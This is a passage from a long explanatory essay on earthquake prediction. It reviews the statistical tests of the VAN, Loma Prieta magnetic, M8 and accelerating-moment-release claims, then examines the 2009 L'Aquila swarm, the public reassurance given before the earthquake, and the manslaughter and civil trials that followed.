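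Critics had complained that the USGS was concentrating too much on one remote valley. While it waited, two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck near large Californian populations, in places with far fewer instruments. This is a fair objection to Parkfield as a way of protecting people, but the experiment worked well as a way of learning about earthquakes. One station recorded accelerations more than twice that of gravity, among the highest ever measured, while nearby stations recorded much weaker shaking. Engineers who design for a single typical level of shaking near a fault would therefore badly underestimate the worst case. Researchers also used the records to follow in detail how slip moved along the fault during the earthquake and in the months after it.

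The experiment had practical benefits that did not depend on prediction. California turned the Parkfield plan into a general procedure for responding to short-term warnings, and scientists used it as a model for handling volcanic unrest at Long Valley and earthquake alerts in southern California. After October 1992 the state knew it could warn seven counties within about an hour in the middle of the night, and several counties had found gaps in their call lists.

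The Parkfield experiment's most useful product for the study of precursors is probably its long record of ordinary days. By 1993 researchers had logged one level A alert, four at level B, 42 at level C and 109 at level D, and the earthquake had still not come. When it did, in September 2004, they could look at what the same instruments recorded. The electric and magnetic sensors were among those that registered nothing significant. By then, researchers in Greece and elsewhere had been claiming for more than twenty years that they could predict earthquakes with such measurements.

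## 1981 to 2009: electrical, magnetic and seismicity-pattern claims under test

In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Panayiotis Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos, reported that electrodes buried in the ground picked up distinctive voltages shortly before earthquakes. Their method, called VAN after their initials, became the most disputed prediction claim of the next two decades. Seismologists also argued over a burst of magnetic noise before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, an algorithm called M8 that searches earthquake catalogues for warning patterns, and a theory that smaller earthquakes become more frequent before a large one. Each claim had some successes, and most of the argument was about how many chance alone would have produced.

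### Voltages in the Greek ground

Sarlis, Skordas and Varotsos (2025), in *Recent Advances on the VAN Method*, describe how it works. Each station has pairs of electrodes, from 50 metres to 20 kilometres apart, that measure the Earth's natural electric field. A "seismic electric signal" is a slow change in that field, lasting from tens of seconds to several hours. A factory or pump nearby can cause similar changes. To exclude these, the group checks that the voltage divided by the distance between electrodes is the same for long and short pairs. The station and the direction of the field suggest where the earthquake will be. The strength of the signal gives its magnitude $M$:

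$$\log_{10}\frac{\Delta V}{L} = aM + b$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the voltage, $L$ is the distance between the electrodes, $a$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, and $b$ comes from past earthquakes in the same area. One extra unit of magnitude therefore makes the signal only 2 to 2.5 times stronger. If noise doubles the apparent signal, the predicted magnitude rises by at least three-quarters of a unit.

The group's preferred explanation is that impurities in rock crystals form tiny electric dipoles, which can suddenly line up when the stress reaches a certain level, producing a current. Others have suggested that the current comes from water carrying charged particles through cracks. Either might happen near a fault, but a station at Ioannina, more than 100 kilometres from the earthquakes, recorded many of the signals while other stations recorded nothing. The group replied that faults conduct electricity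 100 to 1,000 times better than the surrounding rock, and can carry a signal to one distant place but not another.

*Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method* (Jackson, 1996) argued that a precursor without solid statistics should at least be physically plausible. For example, it should have a demonstrated link to stress or strain, and it should also appear during the earthquake, when the fault releases most of the energy. VAN's signals met neither condition. The group answered that its equipment filters out rapid changes, and that these would fade over 100 kilometres anyway. The group may be right, but its own instruments then cannot show whether the signals appear during earthquakes. *Seismomagnetic Effects from the Long-Awaited 28 September 2004 M 6.0 Parkfield Earthquake* (Johnston, Sasai and colleagues, 2006) reported no such signals at Parkfield and added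 that the Greek ones look like the effect of powerful radio transmitters on nearby military bases.

The claimed delay between signal and earthquake also grew over time. In 1981 the group expected earthquakes within minutes or hours of a signal, and by 1984 it expected them 6 to 115 hours afterward. By the mid-1990s the delay was up to a month or two, and in the 2025 paper it is up to six months.

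### How the limits and the random model set the score

The VAN group published its predictions for 1987 to 1989, which gave outsiders something to test. But its papers allowed several different limits on time, distance and magnitude. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, tried them all on the 29 predictions that were complete enough to score:

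| Limits | Correct, if any earthquake within 0.7 units of the predicted magnitude counts | Correct, if the earthquake must also reach magnitude 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, 30 km | 1 | 0 |
| 22 days, 30 km | 4 | 2 |
| 11 days, 120 km | 20 | 9 |
| 22 days, 120 km | 28 | 12 |

The same predictions are almost all right or almost all wrong depending on the time and area limits used to judge them. The loosest limits allow twice the time and 16 times the area of the tightest, which makes the target 32 times larger. Greece is also the most seismically active country in Europe, with a magnitude 5 earthquake about every 20 days.

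Mulargia and Gasperini concluded that luck could explain the successes under every set of limits. They also found that, with the tightest limits, nine predictions came after a matching earthquake and only one came before. This suggested that the predictors were reacting to earthquakes that had already begun, perhaps without realising it.

Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, pointed out that Mulargia and Gasperini had confused the expected number of matching earthquakes with the probability of at least one. In ten coin tosses, the expected number of heads is five, while the probability of at least one head is 99.9%. According to Varotsos, Eftaxias and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply I to "VAN: Candidacy and validation with the latest laws of the game"*, the calculation implied "probabilities" as high as 11 and would have made even a perfect prediction method look like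 luck. They attributed the backward pattern to aftershocks. After removing dependent events, they counted five forward matches and two backward ones for earthquakes of magnitude 5.3 and above. Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996), in *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, objected that the test did not account for how unlikely it was to get the place right by luck.

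These were good objections to the 1992 calculation, but Mulargia and Gasperini (1996) reached the same conclusion after a reassessment in *VAN: Candidacy and validation with the latest laws of the game*. They also found no significant association in a new set of predictions from 1990 to 1992. The VAN group disputed that count too.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, used a method that avoids the coin-toss mistake. He took 28 of the predictions, with limits based on the group's latest rules and a radius of 100 kilometres, and counted the earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more that matched. He then shuffled the dates of the real earthquakes a million times, leaving their places and magnitudes alone, to see how many matches luck would give. The answer depended on the catalogue and on how he removed aftershocks:

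| Earthquakes counted | Hits | Expected by luck | Chance of doing at least as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek catalogue | 7 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| American catalogue | 6 | – | 10–12% |
| Greek catalogue, few aftershocks removed | 6 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| Greek catalogue, more aftershocks removed | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |

Scientists conventionally treat a result as significant if the probability of getting it by chance is below 5%, so VAN passes in two rows and fails in two. Even the two passes overstate the evidence for VAN, because the group had adjusted its rules after seeing the earthquakes. Kagan counted at least six adjustable features in the method, nearly as many as its hits.

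The seven hits also came from only five predictions. The group issued one of these predictions on 30 May 1988, after earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 and 5.5 had struck near the same place earlier that month. Two magnitude 5.0 earthquakes followed in early June, and both counted as hits. Anyone who knew about the May earthquakes and Omori's law could have made that prediction without electrical measurements.

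Kagan showed this by raising an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. This rule also scored seven hits, with 2.2 expected by chance, though he tuned two of its settings to the data and issued more alarms than VAN had. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"*, answered that he had left out several of VAN's successes and that his rule predicted almost nothing but aftershocks, while most of VAN's hits were mainshocks. They are right that predicting a mainshock is more valuable, but VAN then has to do better than chance on mainshocks alone, and it did not do so in the stricter of Kagan's two attempts to isolate them.

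The result could also strongly favour VAN. *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* (Aceves, Park and Strauss, 1996) compared VAN's predictions with random draws from earlier Greek earthquakes. VAN was right 67.9% of the time and the random draws 37.2%, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. With a different method of removing aftershocks, VAN's rate fell to 48%, and the probability of doing that well by chance rose to about 8%. Rhoades and Evison called the whole assessment inconclusive because every evaluator had to settle part of the hypothesis for themselves.

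That seems right about the statistics, but it is hard to defend a method that leaves its evaluators to decide what it predicted. In *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*, a set of letters to Physics Today from 1998, Stavrakakis, who directed Greece's earthquake monitoring institute, wrote that VAN had never successfully predicted a mainshock on sound physical evidence. In another letter, Geller and four colleagues complained that the VAN group had issued 63 predictions in eight and a half years, naming 94 earthquakes. If each prediction stayed open for two months, together they could cover more than ten years. The VAN group fairly replied that each prediction covers only a small part of Greece, but this helps only if everyone agrees beforehand on how large that part is. Hiroo Kanamori of the California Institute of Technology took a middle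 position in *A seismologist's view of VAN* (1996), which suggests that the signals might reflect gas and water moving through the crust. He wanted more research in Greece and warned other countries against adopting the method as if it were ready to use.

### A simple rule that beats chance

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, identify a general problem with tests like Kagan's, which hold the predictions fixed and shuffle the earthquakes. Predictors look at recent earthquakes, so different earthquakes would have led to different predictions. Shuffling also destroys the clustering of real earthquakes, so any method that exploits clustering looks skilful.

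Luen and Stark demonstrated this with a deliberately simple rule, which predicts that any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. They applied it to 2,013 earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, and did not count any earthquake that followed a larger one nearby, which excluded most aftershocks. The rule correctly predicted 85 earthquakes, compared with at most 48 in any of 1,000 shuffled catalogues, so its success is highly significant by the usual standard. The rule is still nearly useless, because it misses about 96% of the earthquakes and most of its alarms are false.

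Their remedy is to keep the real earthquakes and compare the proposed method with a simple rule of this kind. A weather forecaster should likewise have to beat the rule that tomorrow will be like today. The comparison doesn't require a theory of how earthquakes occur at random, which nobody has for the largest ones. Someone still has to choose the simple rule, and a weak one would make the method look better than it is, but anyone can see which rule was chosen.

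The VAN group continues to report successes. On 1 February 2008 it posted a report of a signal, and two weeks later a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, Greece's largest in 25 years, struck the south of the country. The seismologist Gerassimos Papadopoulos objected that the group's reports were too ambiguous to count as predictions, but the group's supporters disputed this. Sarlis and colleagues now claim that signals preceded every strong earthquake in their area between January 2022 and August 2025, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

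That rate is the share of periods without a strong earthquake in which an alarm was on, not the share of alarms that proved false. One signal, in May 2024, was not followed by an earthquake of around magnitude 6 within the six-month limit. The paper points instead to an unusual number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above, ten in the second half of 2024 compared with an average of 4.6. It puts the chance of such a number at 2%, using a formula that assumes earthquakes occur independently. It also counts ten more in the first half of 2025, although the six months were over by then. The earlier criticisms about clustering and shifting limits also apply here.

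### The magnetic signal before Loma Prieta

On 17 October 1989 an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck near Loma Prieta, south of San Francisco. Scholz complains that the USGS had not put instruments there beforehand, although seismologists had urged it to. Antony Fraser-Smith of Stanford University happened to be running a magnetometer for unrelated research at Corralitos, 7 kilometres from the epicentre. It recorded unusual slow fluctuations in the magnetic field during the month before the earthquake. Three hours before the earthquake, the fluctuations rose to about thirty times their normal strength.

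This evidence was stronger than that for most claimed precursors. The instrument had recorded nothing like the signal in two years, and a similar instrument 54 kilometres away recorded no such change. The signal grew as the earthquake approached, and it had a plausible mechanism, since water forced through cracking rock generates electric currents, which produce a magnetic field. The story remains popular, and *A Critical Review of Ground Based Observations of Earthquake Precursors* (2021) lists it as a "classical" case study.

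But the Corralitos evidence came from one instrument and one earthquake. The Earth's magnetic field fluctuates constantly because of activity in the upper atmosphere and beyond, and researchers can remove those fluctuations only by comparing simultaneous records from different places. Johnston and colleagues point out that nobody had corrected the Corralitos record this way. They also note that the earthquake released far more energy than anything before it but produced no correspondingly larger signal.

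Researchers installed more magnetometers in California to look for a repeat of the signal. They found nothing similar at the Northridge earthquake of 1994 (magnitude 6.7) or the Hector Mine earthquake of 1999 (magnitude 7.1), though at Hector Mine a small array began recording only after the mainshock. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake was a better test, and it also produced a null result. In the USGS's longer record from the San Andreas fault, no precursory change appeared on two or more nearby magnetometers for any of about 150 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more.

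Two reanalyses appeared in 2009. Wallace Campbell, a retired USGS geophysicist, attributed the Corralitos signals to natural magnetic disturbances from above the ground. Jeremy Thomas, Jeffrey Love and Malcolm Johnston compared the record with data from distant observatories and concluded that the sensor system had malfunctioned. Fraser-Smith and colleagues rejected Campbell's account in 2011. Neither explanation can be proved now, because there was no second instrument at Corralitos. Still, a faulty sensor would explain both why the signal was so large and why nobody has seen it since.

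### M8 and its real-time test

Vladimir Keilis-Borok and Vladimir Kossobokov developed M8 in Moscow during the 1980s. It needs only an earthquake catalogue. They reasoned that a region nearing a great earthquake becomes unstable and responds more strongly to small disturbances, so its ordinary earthquakes should become more frequent, irregular and clustered.

To look for magnitude 8 earthquakes, M8 draws overlapping circles with a radius of 667 kilometres along the seismic belts. In each circle it tracks the number of mainshocks, how far that number departs from its earlier trend, how tightly the mainshocks cluster in space, and the largest burst of aftershocks. It calculates the first three in two versions each, for a total of seven measures. If at least six of them, including the aftershock measure, become unusually high within three years and stay that way at the next half-yearly update,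 M8 declares a five-year alarm. A second algorithm, MSc, is designed to narrow the alarm area.

In 1992 Kossobokov and two USGS seismologists, John Healy and James Dewey, published the rules and began a test on future earthquakes around the Pacific. This was a large advance on VAN, because nobody could change the limits afterwards. By the end of 1997 five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had occurred in the test area. All five fell within M8's alarms, which covered 36% of the area and time, weighted by how often earthquakes strike each place. Adding MSc reduced this coverage to 18%, and four of the five earthquakes fell within the smaller alarms.

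If each earthquake has a chance $\pi$ of falling inside an alarm by luck, the chance of at least $S$ hits among $Q$ earthquakes is

$$\sum_{x=S}^{Q} \binom{Q}{x}\,\pi^x (1-\pi)^{Q-x}$$

With $\pi = 0.18$, the chance of four or more hits out of five is about 0.5%, so Kossobokov and colleagues announced that the result was significant at above the 99% confidence level.

One fewer hit would have raised the figure to 4.4%. Luen and Stark also object that it treats earthquakes as independent in time and, like Kagan's test, holds the alarms fixed. If clustering meant that the real chance of a lucky hit was 30%, the chance of four hits out of five would be 3%. M8's alarms last five years, so the short bursts that Luen and Stark's rule relied on don't obviously explain its hits. But the calculation doesn't show that M8 outperforms a simpler rule, such as raising an alarm wherever moderate earthquakes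 have recently become common.

M8 did worse when the test used more earthquakes. In the same period there were 19 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more, and a version of M8 for that size predicted ten of them, with alarms covering 40% of the total. The probability of doing at least as well by chance is about 19%. For the version with MSc, which predicted five, that probability is about 9%.

Even if the magnitude 8 result is real, the probability gain is about 3 for M8 and a little over 4 with MSc. An M8 alarm covers an area larger than Peru for five years. Such an alarm might justify checking dams and emergency supplies, but it could not justify an evacuation.

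Keilis-Borok's group later tried to shorten the warning period with a related method that looked for chains of small earthquakes. After claiming two successes in 2003, the group predicted an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more in part of southern California by 5 September 2004, but none occurred.

### Accelerating moment release

A related theory treats a large earthquake as the end of a long approach to a critical point, like water about to boil. As stress builds across a region, patches of highly stressed rock join up, so earthquakes can spread further and grow larger. The total released by moderate earthquakes should then rise faster and faster until the mainshock, following

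$$E(t) = A - B\,(t_f - t)^m$$

Here $E$ is the running total (usually of the square root of each earthquake's energy), $t_f$ is the time of the mainshock, $A$ and $B$ are positive constants, and $m$ is less than 1, which makes the curve steepen as the mainshock approaches. The formula is attractive because fitting the curve before the mainshock would give the mainshock's date.

In 1998 David Bowman and colleagues reported that seismic activity had accelerated before every earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more on the San Andreas system since 1950. For each earthquake, they searched for the circular area where an accelerating curve improved most on a straight-line fit. Because such a search can find patterns in noise, they also ran it on random catalogues, and reported 99.5% confidence that the pattern was not an artefact. However, those catalogues lacked the clustering found in real earthquakes.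 Luen and Stark list the study among those that scatter simulated earthquakes evenly over the region.

In 2008 three USGS seismologists, Jeanne Hardebeck, Karen Felzer and Andrew Michael, repeated the search on simulated catalogues that included ordinary foreshocks and aftershocks but no real acceleration. They found acceleration about as strong as in the real data. They also searched the real catalogue for the opposite pattern, a slowdown before a large earthquake, and found it in California and Nevada and before the great Sumatra earthquake of 2004. If the same method finds both acceleration and slowdown before the same earthquakes, its results mostly reflect researchers' freedom to choose the area and period.

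Supporters had already tried to reduce that freedom by choosing the area from a calculation of where stress should build up before the earthquake. This is better in principle, but the calculation uses the earthquake's fault and slip, which nobody knows beforehand. Arnaud Mignan argued that fitting the curve was the weak part of the research, and that acceleration might still arise from simple loading of the fault without any critical point. That may be so, but it would need a new test, and the earlier successes can't count towards it.

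### Forty nominations

The Sub-Commission on Earthquake Prediction, an international panel, evaluated 40 nominated precursors. Max Wyss, who had published claims about lulls in seismicity, led the review. Nominators had to define the anomaly precisely, show how far it stood out from noise, report it from more than one station, and disclose failures as well as successes.

The first round brought 31 nominations. Geller and colleagues observe that none fully met the criteria, including the three that the reviewers put on their preliminary list. By the end of the second round the list had grown to five entries:

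- foreshocks, hours to months before a mainshock
- "preshocks", a rise in moderate earthquakes months to years before
- a lull in activity before large aftershocks
- a fall in radon in groundwater, before one Japanese earthquake in 1978
- a rise in groundwater level, before one Californian earthquake in 1985

None of the five entries on the list is electrical or magnetic, and three are patterns in the earthquakes themselves. Foreshocks belong on the list, but they are also part of the clustering that any other precursor has to outperform as a predictor. *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* took the short list as strong evidence against useful precursors, since researchers had presumably nominated their best cases. It is some evidence, although a precursor that instruments of the time could not detect would not have been nominated.

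### Can a small earthquake know how large it will become?

Geller and colleagues' argument grew out of a meeting in London in November 1996 and relies on self-organised criticality, which physicists often explain with a pile of sand. If grains fall one at a time, the slope steepens until it is always close to sliding. The next grain may then move a few others or bring down the whole side, and nothing about the grain itself shows which will happen. Small slides far outnumber large ones, in a pattern much like the Gutenberg–Richter law.

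If the Earth's crust is in the same condition, any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one. With a b-value of 1, about one in 100 earthquakes that reach magnitude 4 will go on to reach magnitude 6. Details of stress and rock decide which one, but even if seismologists could measure them, no theory exists for turning them into a prediction. Geller and colleagues added that each failed method should lower our expectations of the next, and that researchers had been failing for over a hundred years.

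Wyss replied in Science that year and again in Nature's 1999 online debate, where he argued that prediction was not yet possible but might be eventually. Lynn Sykes, Bruce Shaw and Christopher Scholz gave a more detailed answer in 1999. They accepted that the crust as a whole may always be near failure, but said this was true only in an uninteresting sense. A great earthquake lowers the stress around its own fault so much that the area stays well below the critical state for decades. The San Francisco Bay area, for example, had many more moderate earthquakes in the decades before 1906 than in the decades after. In their view, a region's return to the critical state would be a long-term warning.

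This reply is convincing on timescales of decades but much less so on timescales of days. The sandpile argument has a gap, because a smooth distribution of earthquake sizes doesn't prove that every fault is always ready to break. Thousands of faults of different sizes, each with its own limits, could produce the same distribution. Even on a real sandpile, the chance of a large slide may depend on the state of the slope, in which case forecasts might be possible.

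The argument is much stronger about earthquake size, and the tiny patch where the 2004 Parkfield rupture started supports it. It can't rule out a slower change over a wider area before the rupture begins. Scholz wrote in 1997 that he had no doubt many earthquakes have real precursors, though he considered it an open question whether anyone could ever use them.

The two sides also disagreed about what should count as a prediction. In an opinion piece that the Seismological Society of America (1997) reprinted, Geller suggested that a useful prediction would need about a 50% chance of being right, to within a day, 50 kilometres and half a unit of magnitude. Sykes and colleagues thought this far too demanding, because a less precise warning covering several years can still help people decide which buildings to strengthen first.

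### Fixing the rules first

By the mid-2000s, nobody in the United States was responsible for settling such disputes. The national council that had endorsed the Parkfield forecast had been dormant for ten years, and its Californian counterpart relied largely on volunteers. In *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*, Jordan blamed much of the controversy on the lack of shared standards and facilities, since individual research groups had neither the resources nor much incentive to run long tests of their own methods.

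A trial version began in California on 1 January 2006. Modellers submitted forecasts to a testing centre in Zürich, which ran separate contests for one-day, one-year and five-year forecasts. Every forecast had to give the expected number of earthquakes in each cell of the same grid of places and magnitudes. The centre could then calculate how probable the actual earthquakes were under each forecast, and the forecast that gave them the highest probability won. A vague forecast scored poorly because it spread its probability over many cells, so modellers could not use vagueness to claim success afterwards.

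The trial's format did not accept yes-or-no alarms, so neither VAN nor M8 could have entered in its usual form. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which grew out of the trial and opened its first testing centre in 2007, aimed to accept alarms as well and to run tests in many countries. It also required comparison with a reference forecast, as Luen and Stark recommend.

Large earthquakes are rare, so its quickest results concern moderate ones. In the first five-year contest, 31 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more struck the Californian test area. Agnès Helmstetter produced the most successful forecast with Kagan and Jackson, who had co-written *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*. The forecast used no precursors and assumed that future earthquakes would occur near the places where small ones had been most common.

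## L'Aquila from 2009: an earthquake swarm, a public reassurance and a trial

While the first of those Californian contests was running, a series of small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, the capital of Italy's Abruzzo region, and officials had to tell them what it meant. Seismologists call such a series a swarm when no mainshock stands out. Nobody could know whether this one would lead to a mainshock or stop. On 31 March 2009 a senior official said publicly that there was no danger. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors later charged the official and six scientists with manslaughter.

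### Three months of tremors

The first tremor came in December 2008, according to a legal analysis of the case by Galluccio (2014), and activity increased in January.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2008 | First tremor, magnitude 1.8 |
| January 2009 onwards | Tremors become frequent; some schools evacuate |
| 17 February | A radon-based prediction by Giampaolo Giuliani proves false |
| 30 March | Magnitude 4.1, the largest of the swarm; another of Giuliani's predictions proves false |
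| 31 March | Government advisers meet in L'Aquila; Bernardo De Bernardinis reassures the public |
| 5 April, shortly before 11 p.m. | Magnitude 3.9, with a 3.5 to follow in the night |
| 6 April, 3:32 a.m. | Magnitude 6.3 mainshock |

Giuliani was a technician at the Gran Sasso physics laboratory near the city. He measured radon with gamma-ray detectors he had designed himself, and the media reported his predictions widely enough that some people left their towns. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the mainshock, although in a popular version of the story he predicted it and officials ignored him.

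The Commission interviewed Giuliani in May 2009 and was not convinced that his readings had any connection with earthquakes. He had no quantitative procedure to support one, and the Commission was dissatisfied with how he distinguished anomalies from background levels. Other researchers had measured radon in the same laboratory for 15 months in 1998 and 1999. They recorded six spikes and two earthquakes within 100 kilometres, one of them only magnitude 3.1. They suggested a possible link, but nobody tested it further.

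The Department of Civil Protection, the national disaster agency, responded to the public alarm by sending its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in L'Aquila. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013), the text of a 2012 talk by the International Commission's chairman, describes the background. In a wiretapped phone call before the meeting, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that "we want to reassure the public". He expected the experts to explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because they would release energy and prevent a damaging earthquake.

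That idea is wrong. It would take about 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, and the largest in the swarm had a magnitude of only 4.1. Small earthquakes also make a large one more likely for a time.

The advisers were more careful, finding no reason to treat a sequence of small earthquakes as a sure precursor of a strong one. This was correct, though Jordan notes that few seismologists would call it complete. But De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who was not a seismologist, had spoken to the press before the meeting. He said that according to scientists "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", and that the situation looked favourable. He added that some of the tremors had been fairly strong but had done little damage. This addition appears in the longer version quoted in the judgment of the Tribunale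 di L'Aquila, the court that later tried him.

People in this part of Italy customarily went outdoors after a strong tremor, sometimes for the whole night. When the magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city on 5 April, Vincenzo Vittorini discussed whether to go out with his wife and their terrified nine-year-old daughter. He remembered official statements that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay in their flat. The building collapsed in the main earthquake a few hours later, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people. Across the region, the earthquake injured at least 1,500 people and destroyed about 20,000 buildings or left them uninhabitable.

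### How likely was a large earthquake?

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, calculated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more within 20 kilometres of where the mainshock began. In ordinary times they would expect one about every 1,200 years. The base rate for a single day is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1200 \times 365} \approx 0.0002\%$$

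(The paper prints 0.002%. This seems to be a slip of one decimal place, since only the smaller figure agrees with the 1,200 years and with the paper's later comparisons.)

Two versions of a clustering model, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby, put the daily chance of a large earthquake just before the mainshock at 0.005% and 0.01%. By these estimates, the swarm had made a large earthquake some 20 to 45 times more likely than usual, but one was still very unlikely on any given day.

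These calculations came years later, but on 31 March a seismologist could have reached a similar figure by hand, scaling down the USGS's 5% chance of a larger earthquake within a week, as in the Haicheng example. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake is about 160 times rarer than one that just exceeds the 4.1 of 30 March, so the chance of one that week was about 0.03%, or one in 3,000.

The size of the gain depends on the area. The International Commission reports a gain of 5 to 25 for an area of 3,600 square kilometres, and about 100 for the 100 square kilometres where the swarm was concentrated. The swarm adds almost the same probability in both cases, but the larger area has a higher base rate, so the ratio is smaller. "Five times more likely" and "a hundred times more likely" could both fairly describe the same day, which is a good reason to give the public the probability as well as the ratio.

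The Commission got a higher chance, about 0.8% over three days, when it used another method, the foreshock formula that Agnew and Jones had developed for California. It warned that both methods were so uncertain that the difference between their results might not mean much.

Italy's earthquake record may have made the swarm seem more ominous than it was. Of 26 major Italian earthquakes in the previous 60 years, six (23%) had a foreshock of at least magnitude 4 within three days and 10 kilometres. But far fewer than 23% of magnitude 4 earthquakes are followed by a major one. L'Aquila had no foreshock by this definition, because the 4.1 came a week before the mainshock and the 3.9 was slightly too small.

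### Would it have been worth evacuating?

van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, combined earthquake probabilities with estimates of the damage and the cost of moving people. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

Gulia and colleagues later repeated the analysis with newer data. They valued a life at $1 million and tried evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50, evacuating someone is worthwhile if their chance of dying that day is more than one in 20,000. If a magnitude 6.3 earthquake would kill one in ten people in the weakest buildings, a 0.01% chance of that earthquake gives each of them a one in 100,000 chance of dying that day, which justifies spending only $10 per person on evacuation.

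The answer depends on the value put on a life. American government agencies use a value around ten times as high, which would raise the benefit in this example to $100 a day and justify evacuation at the two lower costs. The case against evacuating the whole city is much stronger than the case against evacuating its weakest houses.

Gulia and colleagues also found a much higher probability when they let the b-value change. It had been about 1.0 in the years before the swarm and fell to 0.66 in the last week, meaning that the larger earthquakes had become relatively more common. They extrapolated from magnitude 1.3, the smallest they could count reliably, to 6.3. Over those five units the change in slope multiplies the expected number of large earthquakes by

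$$10^{(1.0-0.66)\times 5} \approx 50$$

The daily chance rose to about 0.45% just before the mainshock. By this method, evacuating people from the most vulnerable buildings at $50 a day would have been justified three days earlier.

This result comes from a single swarm, which researchers studied because a disaster followed. Extrapolating across five units of magnitude also makes the result very sensitive to small errors in the slope. Gulia and colleagues want tests on many past swarms, including those that no large earthquake followed, and then on future ones. They also point out that even at 0.45%, the chance of no such earthquake that day was above 99%.

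Officials therefore had good reasons not to evacuate the city on 31 March. But they had no good reason to discourage people from going outdoors after a strong tremor, a customary precaution that took little effort. They could have said that a large earthquake was much more likely than usual but would probably not happen, and that it was sensible for anyone in a weak building to sleep elsewhere if they wanted to.

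### The criminal case

In June 2010 prosecutors indicted De Bernardinis and six scientists. The American Geophysical Union and several other scientific societies wrote to Italy's president in protest. Many scientists believed Italy was prosecuting the seven for failing to predict an earthquake.

In the court documents, the defendants were instead accused of a "generic and ineffective" risk assessment and of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. According to the charge, their positions gave them a duty to assess the risk and to inform people clearly, correctly and completely. A prosecutor could argue that they had failed in these duties without claiming that anyone could have predicted the earthquake.

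To prove manslaughter, the prosecution also had to show that the advice had led to deaths. It argued that people usually left their houses after strong tremors, that the reassurance persuaded some of them to stay inside, and that they died as a result. The charge names each victim and the house where they died, and much of the evidence was testimony like Vittorini's. Galluccio identifies two central questions in the judgment, whether the reassurance caused the deaths and whether the defendants were negligent.

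The claim that official reassurance persuaded people to stay indoors is plausible for Vittorini's family, because he took part in the decision and could explain it. It is harder to establish for victims when nobody who shared in their decision survived. The city had been through three months of tremors, including a stronger one the week before that did little harm, and many residents would probably have stayed in bed on 5 April whatever officials had said. Relatives also gave their accounts after the disaster, when the reassurance had become notorious, which may have affected how they remembered its influence.

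In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Billi agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but held that the defendants had assessed the risk superficially and wrongly reassured the public.

In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted all six scientists, judging their assessment by the knowledge available at the time. It held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance, which he had given before the meeting, and reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the acquittals and his conviction in November 2015, the news site Blitz quotidiano reported. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

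### Who should pay?

The civil cases continued for much longer. In October 2022 a court in L'Aquila ruled on the collapse of a six-storey block in via Campo di Fossa. It awarded compensation but attributed 30% of the fault to the victims because they had stayed inside after two tremors that night. ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling 'blames victims'* (2022) describes the national outcry that followed. The mother of one victim, herself a lawyer, objected in VelvetMAG (2022) that the young people had been reassured. The court rejected the claims against the city, which then asked the relatives to pay its legal costs.

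The two tremors had magnitudes of 3.9 and 3.5. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) calls them strong, while its *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023) calls them slight. By the clustering model's figures, people who went back to sleep took a risk of about one in 10,000 that a large earthquake would strike within a day. It is hard to call this careless without hindsight, especially since a senior official had told them there was no danger.

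About 30 other families sued the prime minister's office, which is responsible for the Civil Protection Department, for 22.5 million euros over the reassurance. In what appears to be the same case, a civil court awarded 30 plaintiffs 8 million euros because of De Bernardinis's statements, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*.

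The relatives of seven students, however, lost their case. In 2022 a court cleared the prime minister's office of blame for the students' deaths, and a second ruling upheld that decision in July 2024. ANSA (2024) reports that the relatives must pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs, on the grounds that the students' imprudent conduct had contributed to their deaths. According to L'Indipendente (2024), the judges also rejected the suggestion that the experts had set out to calm the population and play down their own data.

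These outcomes may be legally consistent, perhaps because the 30 plaintiffs could show that the victims had relied on De Bernardinis's words and the students' relatives could not. But the combination is harsh for the residents. The criminal courts convicted an official of manslaughter over the reassurance, and civil courts then blamed some of the dead for staying indoors.

### Attack on science or judgment on a public statement?

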